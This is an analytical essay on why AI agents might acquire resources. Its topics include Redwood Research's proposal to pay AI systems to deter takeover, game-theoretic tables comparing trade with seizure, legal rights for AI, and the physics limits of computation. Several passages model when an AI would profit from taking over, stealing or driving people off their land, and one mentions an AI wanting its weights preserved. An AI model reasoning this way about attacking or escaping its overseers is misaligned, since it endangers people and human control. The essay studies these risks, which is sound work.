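Relying on modest goals to limit resource acquisition has a serious weakness, because the limit would have to hold in every sufficiently powerful system. But customers pay for systems that persist at the customers' own problems, and a system that took over their servers for its own purposes would fail commercially. The market therefore favours systems that work hard at assigned tasks more clearly than it favours systems that seek resources without limit.

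### Giving an agent what it wants

Shulman suggested in 2010 that, if reliably safe AI systems proved infeasible, developers could build systems that could be satisfied with few resources. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning a conflict.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a procedure based on this idea. Its main example is a system that wants a high score on each task. Developers could easily grant this by calculating a training update from a perfect score without applying that update to the model they deploy. To decide how large a reward to give, they would offer the system a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99 per cent chance of whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide. They would adjust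 the guaranteed reward until the system was indifferent, then give it that reward after every task on which they did not catch it undermining their control.

Suppose the system values its favourite outcome at 1, the payment for cooperating at 0.99, and getting caught or going unpaid at 0. If it believes with probability c that the developers will pay, cooperating is worth 0.99c, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was higher than 0.99c. At c = 0.95, this threshold is about 94 per cent. At c = 0.5, it is just under 50 per cent. A system that wants very little could therefore be dangerous if it did not trust its developers to pay.

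The procedure also fails if the system is almost certain to win, or if it wants something else that people can't easily provide. Redwood Research considers a system whose motivations are nine-tenths easy to satisfy and one-tenth ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy part, the ambitious part determines most of what the system does, although the system could still lose what developers give it if someone catches it. Developers would need good evidence that the system has no worse motivations behind the preferences they are satisfying.

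They would also need to find out what those preferences are. The post describes two trials of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it refused both options. It generally denied having preferences of its own, and two trials can't establish whether that was true.

An agent that dislikes risk will accept a smaller guaranteed amount instead of trying to seize more. Suppose an agent can have 25 units of a resource for certain or try to seize 100, and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to the amount, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 25 per cent. If its utility is the square root of the amount, the certain option has a utility of 5 and success has a utility of 10, so it will try only if its chance is above 50 per cent.

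*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to train AI systems to be risk-averse so that cooperative arrangements with them would be feasible. The researchers used twelve versions of a constitution, a document describing the character they wanted. As a side effect, the training made the systems more likely to prefer myopic rewards. The researchers advise against relying on the method for safety until people understand such effects.

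### Goals that penalise using resources

LessWrong gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which directly limits its growth. Few people would want a machine that did nothing else, but designers could add a penalty for resource use to an ordinary goal. The chess robot with h units of hardware had a utility of 10√h. If each unit also subtracts 0.25, the robot stops at 400 units, because the next unit would add slightly less than 0.25.

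With a smaller penalty of 0.005 per unit, the robot would continue to a million units. The right penalty also changes as the robot improves. If it learned to use its hardware twice as effectively, so that its utility was 20√h, the penalty of 0.25 would stop it at 1,600 units instead of 400.

Designers must also decide which resources to count. If the penalty applies only to hardware that the robot owns, the robot could rent hardware or build a second robot that has no penalty. The second option is a version of Yudkowsky's example of a lazy agent that builds a tireless servant. If the penalty covers everything that anyone uses because of the robot, it would discourage much of the robot's useful work, since producing a good chess book, for example, also uses paper and electricity.

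Penalties for side effects raise a similar question. If the robot loses utility whenever its surroundings differ from how they are now, whoever changed them, it has a reason to stop the neighbours from building a shed. If it loses utility only for changes it causes, it needs a way to work out what would have happened without it. Such a penalty may restrain the robot in familiar situations, but how well it does so depends on how well its designers have specified which changes count and how the robot should identify them.

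### Discounting and deadlines

Omohundro's chess robot wanted resources early, but an agent that gives less weight to the future may prefer to spend what it has. Suppose the paperclip agent can turn its resources into paperclips now, or invest them so that they grow by 5 per cent a year and make paperclips later. With a discount rate γ per year, waiting t years multiplies the value of its resources by

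(1.05 × γ)ᵗ

If γ is 0.97, each year of waiting multiplies the value by 1.0185, so after 50 years it is about 2.5 times as high. If γ is 0.94, each year multiplies it by 0.987, and after 50 years about half is left. An agent with a γ of 0.97 therefore keeps investing, while one with a γ of 0.94 makes paperclips immediately.

If growth never slowed, an agent that gained by waiting one year would also gain by waiting another, so it would accumulate resources forever and never make a paperclip. In practice, physical limits force growth to slow. Yudkowsky puts the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that started with all of this energy and increased its use by 5 per cent a year would need the Sun's entire output after about 440 years. Slower growth would eventually give the agent a reason to start making paperclips, but by then it would have taken all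 the resources nearby.

Diminishing returns could stop it much earlier. If utility rises with the square root of the number of paperclips, a year's growth of 5 per cent raises utility by only about 2.5 per cent. At γ = 0.97, this no longer makes up for the delay, so an agent choosing a single date to spend everything would choose today.

A deadline similarly rules out slow projects such as building spaceships, but a system with a short task could still take resources already within reach. If the chess robot's goal covered only a ten-hour tournament, it would have no use for a processor that took 20 hours to get. But if it could start using an idle server within seconds, the server might help even in a game lasting a few minutes.

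An AI system could also care about what happens long after its current task ends. Redwood Research gives the example of a system that wants its developers to permanently store its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Impatience can make theft more attractive. Suppose an agent can either earn 4 units a day by honest work or steal 10 units today and get switched off tonight. With a daily discount factor of γ, honest work is worth 4/(1 − γ) in total. The agent works if γ is 0.9, because the total is 40, but steals if γ is 0.5, because the total is only 8. Heavy discounting makes long campaigns of conquest less likely, but it also makes later punishment a weaker deterrent.

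### When trade beats seizure

An agent can often get what it wants by buying it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two writers who expected trade to protect people. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, and Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade. In the regional model, however, the agent trades only while trading is the better option, so any protection would last only that long.

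Suppose the people in the valley sell the paperclip agent timber that is worth 10 units a year to it. If the agent drove them out and used its own machines on their land, it would get 50 units a year. An attack uses up 100 units and has a 60 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the agent gets nothing more from the valley. Over n years, trade brings in 10n units, while attacking brings in 0.6 × 50n − 100 = 30n − 100 on average. Attacking is better if the agent is planning for more than five years.

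Suppose the machines could get only 15 units a year from the land because they lack the valley people's knowledge of the forest. Attacking would then bring in 9n − 100, which is always less than trade would. The people are protected because the agent could not do much better with their land than they do, and because it might lose. An agent with a better chance of winning or better machines would need a different reason to leave them alone.

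Weaker parties may be able to make an attack use more of the attacker's resources. In his 2010 slides, Omohundro describes a defender that makes its physical form hard to sense and its actions hard to predict. An attacker has to know where matter and energy are before it can use them. The defender presumably has an advantage because setting a hard puzzle takes much less computation than solving it. According to the abstract of a related talk on Self-Aware Systems, this contest, which he calls "Mutually Assured Distraction", would use up both sides' resources and so give them an incentive to make peace.

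A program can defend itself by scrambling its data and scattering copies of itself, but Omohundro says that this lets weaker agents withstand stronger ones only "within certain bounds". The defence also works less well for people, because they need fields, water and air, which an attacker would know where to find.

### Legal rights that make trade credible

Two sides may attack each other because each expects the other to attack, even if both would gain from peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that current law would put people and capable AI systems in this position. An AI system is its owner's property, and a company has good reason to replace a system that only partly shares its aims. The system has a reason to prevent this permanently, because a partial victory would leave people able to strike back.

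Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does:

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI system attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

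Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not help much, because the systems already expect people to shut them down. They argue that a right not to be shut down would not help much either, because it would benefit AI systems only at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more capable. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People could then, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer.

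Salib and Goldstein argue that a very large number of small deals could discourage humans and AI systems from attacking each other. Each deal would leave both parties better off, and an attack would end all future trade. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer be there to sue.

Suppose the table also included future trade, worth a further 3,000 to each side if neither attacked. Peace would then be worth 6,000 to each side, more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent. But if the other side is going to attack, attacking first is still better than doing nothing. Holding back is therefore better only if the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back too. More valuable trade makes peace easier to reach. If trade were worth 6,000 to each side, a 20 per cent likelihood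 would be enough.

The prospect of future trade matters only to an agent that cares about the future. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that training for risk aversion makes systems favour immediate rewards. If so, such training might make systems less willing to risk conflict but also less motivated to keep the peace for the sake of future trade.

Cooperation in repeated dealings can also break down if both sides know when the dealings will end. Omohundro explains that two fully rational players who know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play will both cheat in the last round, since there is no later round in which to retaliate. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. He argues that players with limited computing power can avoid this. If keeping track of the rounds takes more computation than cheating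 in the last one is worth, the best strategy is tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

AI systems might also be able to make promises credible in ways that people can't. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, mentions their potential ability to modify themselves and to model one another. It also warns that the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the parties become more capable. Omohundro imagines agents showing each other their source code along with proofs that they will cooperate. People have no source code to show, so any resulting peace might include only AI systems.

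Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would run a real risk by trying. They accept that much more powerful systems might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them. Their proposal therefore works best for the systems that Shulman thought had the least incentive to fight. It could also help create the more powerful systems it doesn't cover, if trade lets an AI system accumulate resources until it no longer needs human trading partners.

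### Comparative advantage and replacement

Trade can be worthwhile even with someone who is worse at everything. Economists call the reason comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
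| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is greater for buns. It makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, which saves work in both countries. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could do every job better than people might still hire them for some, because time spent on those jobs would keep it from more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein expect this to keep people useful to AI systems for much longer than many commentators think.

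MIRI's essay accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes both countries will continue to exist. Freedonia gains an hour by trading with Sylvania, but it might gain far more by taking Sylvania's land and settling its own, faster workers there. Yudkowsky compares people to horses, which lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate.

The disagreement over whether AI systems would trade with people is about what is scarce. If an AI system has a fixed amount of computing power and can't easily get more, its time is valuable and human labour saves some of it. If it can build more computers with the land and energy that people use, it should compare a person's work with what those computers would produce. Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but not that people's wages would pay for their food,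 or that trading with them would be better for the system than replacing them. Legal rights could help by making theft riskier, as long as someone could still enforce them.

### Whether a superintelligence would spare a little sunlight

Even if neither trade nor the threat of resistance protects people, they might survive because they need so little. The solar system is so vast that an AI system with access to all of it could leave the Earth alone and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky wrote his essay for MIRI to refute this argument.

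Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all of its light. Leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give someone $77, but he would need a reason to. So would the superintelligence, since it could use the extra energy for something it does value.

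This argument is convincing against the claim that abundance alone would protect people, and it agrees with the regional model. But the figure also implies that very little concern would be enough. If the agent's utility were proportional to the energy it collected, it would leave the gap as long as it valued a living Earth more than about one two-billionth of the Sun's total output.

Yudkowsky agrees that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the agent wants to spare people. But he argues that if it does, the size of the solar system is irrelevant, because keeping everyone alive would take only about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The forest example suggests he goes too far, since an agent with the same weak preference left most of the forest standing when it had more land. Abundant resources can make a weak preference for sparing people enough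 to save them, but they make no difference if the agent has no such preference.

Sunlight may also be the smallest part of what an AI would give up by sparing people. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence with insatiable preferences would want to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, and ideally none. People who had built one could build another. An agent that cared only slightly about them might therefore let them live but take away their computers, or keep them under guard. It would be trying to avoid losing a share of everything it could ever acquire, which is far more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income.

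## Why an agent might compute before it acts and turn matter into computers

An agent that has acquired energy and matter still has to decide how to use them. In his 2010 slides, Omohundro predicted that it would favour the virtual because bits are "much cheaper to move" than atoms. The size of this difference depends partly on two other ways of saving free energy that he had mentioned at the Singularity Summit: building with atomic precision, and computing in ways that need not generate heat.

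The slides call matter built this precisely "eutactic". A list of atoms and their positions would completely specify a eutactic object, so making one would resemble copying a file. Omohundro called this "the ultimate virtualization", but the object is virtual only in that it has an exact description. A eutactic paperclip still weighs a gram and computes nothing, and an agent that wanted one would still have to find the atoms and put them together.

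Atomic precision would also weaken the argument that computing takes fewer resources than moving matter. At Stanford, Omohundro argued that a system with an exact model of an object's atoms could in principle build it or take it apart while releasing arbitrarily little heat. It would form each chemical bond slowly and capture the energy released, much as an electric car recharges its battery when it brakes. If he is right, no law of physics makes moving atoms wasteful, and the case for going digital depends on the agent's technology.

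### The energy in a bit

Computing has a minimum energy requirement of its own. As Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proved in 1961 that a computer must give off a certain amount of heat for each bit it deletes. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

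The heat comes from losing information. Before erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 either way. The physical difference between the two cases cannot disappear, so it passes into the random motion of nearby atoms. Ordinary chips lose information constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The paper describes the gate as forgetting its inputs, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

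Lifting a kilogram by one metre takes 9.8 joules. At the Landauer limit, the same energy would erase about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, enough to wipe some 430 million one-terabyte drives. This comparison somewhat overstates how little energy computing needs relative to moving matter. Lifting the kilogram stores the energy, and a machine could recover most of it by lowering the weight again, whereas the heat from erasure is lost. Moving the kilogram sideways has no fixed minimum energy, and no existing computer works anywhere near the Landauer limit.

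According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), NVIDIA's R200, an AI chip entering mass production in 2026, performs about 2.5 × 10¹³ simple arithmetic operations per joule at its advertised peak. The Landauer limit allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, 14 million times as many. Sharma warns that these units are not strictly comparable, because a single operation changes many bits.

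*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even an ideal CMOS chip would have to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each four-bit operation. As a rough correction, if every switch erases one bit, the R200 uses about 5,000 to 500,000 times the minimum energy.

Part of this gap will remain as long as chips use ordinary transistors. Heat disturbs the charge that stores a bit, and Ho and colleagues estimate that storing it reliably takes 10 to 100 times the energy of the Landauer limit. They estimate that conventional chips can reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, nearly 190 times the R200's peak. The experiments in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) found that standard memory cells use more energy than the limit even when the erasure takes effectively unlimited time.

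For real workloads, which also use energy for cooling and moving data, Sharma assumes about 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, lifting the kilogram takes as much energy as ten trillion operations. A calculation of that size uses about as much energy as it saves if it can spare the agent one unnecessary lift, and saves about a thousand times what it uses if it can spare the agent a thousand.

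Omohundro's slogan is about moving bits, which often takes more energy inside a computer than calculating with them. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), a 32-bit calculation takes about 1.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes about 1,300. Ho and colleagues' figures imply about 320 for the same fetch. An agent that wants a lot of computing therefore has a reason to put memory and processors close together, which may mean building new machines instead of borrowing scattered ones. Moving data still takes little energy compared with moving objects. By the same figures, sending a gigabyte to a neighbouring chip takes at most about 0.08 joules, less than a hundredth of the energy needed to lift the kilogram.

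### Computing without erasing

Landauer's formula applies only to erasing, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid the minimum. Landauer considered this but dropped the idea, because the machine would fill its memory with records of every step. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records without erasing them. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its starting state. This takes twice as long, although Bennett showed in 1989 that a little extra memory can reduce the delay considerably.

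Real circuits also give off heat when their voltage changes, and more when it changes quickly. In 2022, Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how the heat from a reversible computer falls as the computer slows down. If the heat from each operation is proportional to speed, ten chips running at a tenth of full speed do the same work per second as one chip at full speed and give off a tenth of the heat.

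An agent also has reason to build more computers because extra hardware can substitute for energy. An agent with plenty of matter but little power would do best with many slow machines, while one with plenty of power but few materials would run a few machines fast.

The measured savings are modest so far. In August 2025, Earley's company, Vaire Computing, tested a reversible chip called Ice River that used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. A few months earlier, Kahn (2025) had reported the company's unverified claim that its technology could halve the electricity that many computations need. Simulations at Sandia, a US national laboratory, suggest that gains of up to a thousandfold are possible. But reversible chips are slow, and using more of them to compensate raises the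 price.

### Trying things out in software

Digital form has advantages besides low energy use. A program can copy a file exactly, while a copied machine part always differs slightly from the original. An agent can also simulate years of wear in minutes, and if a simulated boiler explodes, it can reload a saved state.

Exact copies also let an agent repair errors. If it keeps three copies of a bit, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, and goes by the majority, it gets the wrong value about three times in a million. Omohundro expected systems to keep copies of their utility functions in safe places for this kind of reason. In his 2010 slides, however, he listed low redundancy among the features of an efficient system and noted that a system with all these features would be "very vulnerable in conflict". The number of copies an agent keeps therefore depends on what it expects to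 go wrong.

Simulation is attractive mainly because trial and error uses fewer resources in a simulation than in the physical world. Suppose the paperclip agent needs a new wire-bending machine. Each design would bring in between 0 and 1,000 extra paperclips, with every amount equally likely, and a test reveals the amount. If the agent tests n designs, the best one will bring in 1,000 × n/(n + 1) extra paperclips on average. Each prototype uses materials worth 10 paperclips, while each simulation uses electricity worth 0.1.

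| | Prototypes | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of designs to test | 9 | 99 |
| Average gain from the best design | 900 | 990 |
| Used up by testing | 90 | 9.9 |
| Net gain | 810 | 980.1 |

With simulation, the agent tests eleven times as many designs, uses up about a ninth as much, and builds a better machine. After 99 tests, another test would add less than 0.1 paperclips on average, so the agent stops testing and builds the best design.

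The table assumes that a simulation gives the same result as a prototype. If the simulation leaves out how wire stretches when hot, some designs will score too high, and the highest of 99 scores is especially likely to belong to one of them. The agent would then do better to simulate all 99 and build prototypes of the few that score highest. In a field where it has no reliable model, it might skip simulation.

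Simulated trials also use some energy, even on ideal hardware. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) calculates the minimum for a robot that plans by predicting the results of its actions one step at a time. Each predicted state overwrites the one before, and the step releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit about the old state that the robot could not recover from the new one. If a step loses a thousand bits, the minimum at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. This minimum is irrelevant to an agent using current technology, because its transistors and wires need far more energy.

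### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

An agent needs some computers to plan, but it might turn a whole planet into computers if its goal itself required a lot of computation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, relate Minsky's example of a program that takes over the Earth to build supercomputers, so that it can search through proofs more efficiently and settle the Riemann hypothesis.

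The example works because the Riemann agent's goal requires only computing. The agent has no use for matter except to build, power and protect its computers, whereas a paperclip agent must keep some metal for paperclips.

The extra computers might not help the agent much. Suppose the agent tries every possible proof in order of length, with ten choices at each step, so that there are 10ⁿ proofs of n steps. A thousand times as many computers would let it search only three steps further in the same time. If converting the Earth multiplied its computing power by 10²⁰, it could search 20 steps further.

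A better method could help the agent more than a huge increase in hardware. If each step of a proof has 10 possible choices, the agent can search all proofs of up to 20 steps with 10²⁰ attempts. If it found a way to rule out half the choices at each step, the same number of attempts would cover 28 steps. Reaching 28 steps by the old method would take 100 million times as many computers. An agent good enough at mathematics might therefore find a proof on a modest machine, or make more progress by improving its method than by taking over power stations.

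Minsky's agent could also wait instead of adding computers, since one computer running for a thousand years does the same search as a thousand computers running for one year. It has a reason to expand if it wants the proof soon, or if it expects someone to switch it off or its hardware to fail before it finishes. Since it does not know how long the shortest proof is, or whether one exists, it could never conclude from a failed search that it had enough computers.

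### How much matter should go into computers

Most goals require matter for uses other than computing. The resource balance principle implies that an agent should turn matter into computers only while the next tonne would serve its goals better as a computer than in any other use.

Suppose the paperclip agent has a stock of metal and makes c tonnes of it into computers that control its machines. The machines then turn a fraction c/(c + 1) of the remaining metal into paperclips and spoil the rest. With one tonne of computers, they spoil half, and with nine tonnes they spoil a tenth. The best division depends on how much metal there is:

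| Metal (tonnes) | Made into computers (tonnes) | Share made into computers |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9 | 9% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 999,999 | 999 | 0.1% |

As the agent gets richer, it builds more computers but devotes a smaller share of its metal to them. The share falls because better control can only reduce waste. Each paperclip contains a fixed amount of steel, so there is a limit to how many a tonne can yield. If more computing kept multiplying the output without limit, the share could stay the same or rise.

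This result conflicts with the common assumption that information processing and storage are good measures of how much value resources could produce under nearly any goal. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) make this assumption in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, reasoning that resources help with nearly all goals and that even an action valued for its own sake involves a change of information. But turning steel wire into paperclips also changes information, and an agent that converted its steel into processors would end up with fewer paperclips. Computing capacity is a good measure for an agent that wants knowledge, proofs or simulated minds, but a poor one for an agent that wants steel objects.

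An agent that wanted only computing could divert a great deal of energy to it. Sharma estimates that data centres used about 0.24 per cent of the world's primary energy in 2024, so devoting all the world's primary energy to computing would increase their share about 400 times. He concludes from this type of calculation that how people allocate energy limits machine computing much more than the total supply does. The obvious source for an agent with no interest in farming, heating or transport would be the energy people now use for them.

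### Work that computers cannot speed up

Even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to wait for physical processes. Suppose a bridge takes 10 days to design and 90 days to build, mostly because concrete sets slowly. An infinitely fast computer would reduce the total from 100 days to 90. Any further reduction would require better machinery or a different material, which computing could help to discover.

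A lack of information about the world can also limit what an agent can do. Quanta Magazine gives the example of milk stirred into coffee, which someone could in theory separate again, but only if they knew the path of every drop of milk. Similarly, an agent planning to log a valley needs to know where the trees are and how wet the ground is. If it has not surveyed the valley, a larger computer will mostly give it more precise answers based on the same guesses.

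Actuators, the machines that act on the world, also have limits. At Stanford, Omohundro described a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for a one-kilogram device that would build products atom by atom. It would use 1.3 kilowatts and produce a kilogram an hour at about a dollar per kilogram. Drexler, who was in the audience, objected that Omohundro was "crediting the device with too much ability". He said it could make only a limited class of things, and certainly not reversibly. This matters because Omohundro's claim that building need not produce heat depends on reversible construction.

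Suppose the device could nonetheless copy itself once an hour. After 43 hours, there would be about nine trillion copies. They would weigh less than a hundred-millionth of a per cent of the Earth's mass but need more than 10¹⁶ watts, over 500 times as much power as humanity uses now. An agent converting the Earth into computers would therefore run short of energy long before rock. It would also need the right materials. Drexler's design used acetone as one of its fuels, and today's chips require very pure silicon and specialised factories.

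Heat would be a further problem. Omohundro cited another of Drexler's designs, in which ten billion tiny mechanical computers would fit into about a cubic millimetre and together use 600 watts. He accepted that the machine would have to be somewhat larger to get rid of the heat. Spreading a computer out makes cooling easier but slows communication between its parts. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres in each clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100 chip, which runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

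According to Sandberg and colleagues' equations, a computer that works at the Landauer limit in deep space erases fewer bits per unit of energy as its power rises, because it gets hotter. The temperature of an object that loses heat only by radiation rises with the fourth root of its power, so sixteen times as much power doubles the temperature. This doubles the energy needed for each erasure, so the computer erases only eight times as many bits per second. A larger computer would stay cooler at the same power, which is one more reason to use a lot of matter and run it slowly.

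The computation that some problems require grows faster than any computer could. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation burning all the ordinary matter in a supercluster of galaxies over 10³³ years could erase about 10⁸⁰ bits. If testing one key erases a thousand bits, trying every key would use up the whole supercluster. Reversible or quantum computers could do much better, but a longer key would restore the difficulty. An agent that wanted to read the message would have more success getting the key from whoever held it, for example by bribery.

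### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Under Landauer's formula, the energy needed to erase information is proportional to temperature, so an agent might get more computation from its energy by saving it until the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues used this idea to suggest that astronomers might see no sign of alien civilisations because the aliens are aestivating, the summer equivalent of hibernating.

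Space is filled with background radiation at about 3 kelvins. This radiation will cool as the universe expands, reaching a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule of energy could then erase roughly 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that converting the Earth's mass into energy at that time could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

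An agent with reversible computers would still have a reason to wait, because even these computers have to erase bits to correct errors and make blank memory. It would not wait forever, because the temperature eventually stops falling. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a more practical stopping point of 10⁻⁸ kelvins, about 270 billion years from now, when quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Stopping then would reduce the gain from a factor of 10³⁰ to about 300 million.

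Waiting this long makes sense only for an agent that barely discounts the future. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilisation running as software could pause itself, so the wait would seem to take no time. This works if the agent discounts by the time it experiences, but if its utility function discounts by calendar years, pausing makes no difference and it should compute now.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the physical argument. They accept Landauer's formula but point out that a computer need not release its heat into the background radiation. It can instead use anything that has not yet reached maximum disorder. At any temperature, using up one bit of the remaining order erases one bit of memory.

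An agent with two metal blocks, one at 400 kelvins and the other at 100, can run an ideal engine between them to erase bits until both are at 250 kelvins. If it takes one joule to warm each block by one kelvin, the blocks' total entropy, a measure of disorder, rises by ln(250²/(400 × 100)), or about 0.45 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives about 4.7 × 10²² erasures. The temperature of the sky does not affect this result, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

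Waiting would help only after the agent controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference within it. Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed that an agent's store of energy could do work but could not absorb disorder. The present universe, with its hot stars and cold planets, contains plenty of things that can do both. The reply is convincing on this point, although its authors caution that their simple model of the background radiation may not hold in an expanding universe.

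The dispute is about when to use resources, and is no reason to delay acquiring them. Sandberg and colleagues describe civilisations that expand first and then go dormant. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of the universe is an additional incentive to control as much of it as possible, including inert matter at a uniform temperature. An agent could build insulated containers from such matter, trap radiation in them, and exploit the temperature difference once the universe has cooled.

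Bennett and colleagues also observe that the same reasoning applies beyond computing. An agent that wanted to arrange galaxies into works of art would lose energy to friction rather than to computing errors, and would have the same reasons for and against waiting. Patient and economical agents therefore have an advantage in the far future, whether their goals are digital or physical.

### Evidence from human economies

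If agents move away from physical things because bits take fewer resources, human economies should show some sign of it. People have replaced letters with email and film with digital photographs, and many companies now sell software or designs. In *Society International Talk*, Omohundro (2014) predicted that much of the value created by AI and robotics would be "in ideas".

An economy can use more materials even as ideas make up a growing share of the value it produces. Suppose it produces 100 units of physical goods and nothing digital, and later produces 110 units of physical goods and 190 of digital services. The physical share has fallen from 100 to 37 per cent, but the economy makes more physical goods. Something like this has happened worldwide. Total energy use and the extraction of raw materials have both grown while computers have spread.

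It may still have slowed their growth. A video call uses far less energy than a flight, but the saving depends on how many of the callers would otherwise have flown. Cheap communication can also create physical demand, for example when online shops make it easier to order goods from another continent. The worldwide totals don't show these effects separately from those of growth in population and income.

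Sharma cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projections that they will use about 945 by 2030. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations computers perform per joule has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. If that continued, computers would perform about 4.7 times as many operations per joule in 2030 as in 2024. Data centres using 2.3 times as much electricity could then do more than ten times as much computing.

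Energy use can therefore rise or fall as efficiency improves. The paperclip agent ran eleven times as many tests when each test used a hundredth of the resources, so its testing used less in total. Data centres use more electricity because demand for computing grows faster than efficiency does. An AI system with a use for almost unlimited computing would resemble the data centres, and might build more chips if they became more efficient.

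Human economies are also an imperfect guide because people have bodies. Even people who spend most of their time online need food, warmth and housing, which keeps physical production high. An AI system would need none of these, but it would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips for as long as it ran.

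## Whether the goal itself can be met in digital form

When computing takes few resources, an agent has a reason to plan with computers and to build more of them. But whether a digital paperclip counts as a paperclip depends on what the agent's utility function refers to. Some functions would give a digital paperclip part of the value of a steel one.

### When the digital version is worth more

Suppose an agent has a fixed budget of some resource, such as energy. A physical paperclip uses C units of it and has a value of 1. A digital paperclip with fidelity f uses c(f) units, and the utility function gives it v(f), a share of the physical paperclip's value. Each unit of the budget yields a value of 1/C when the agent makes physical paperclips and v(f)/c(f) when it makes digital ones. The agent therefore prefers the digital version when

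v(f)/c(f) > 1/C

Higher fidelity usually raises both v and c, so the most detailed digital version need not be the best one. For example, an agent with a budget of 1,000 units might have these options:

| Version | Units per paperclip | Value of each | Number the agent can make | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Crude digital | 1 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Good digital | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
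| Very detailed digital | 50 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |

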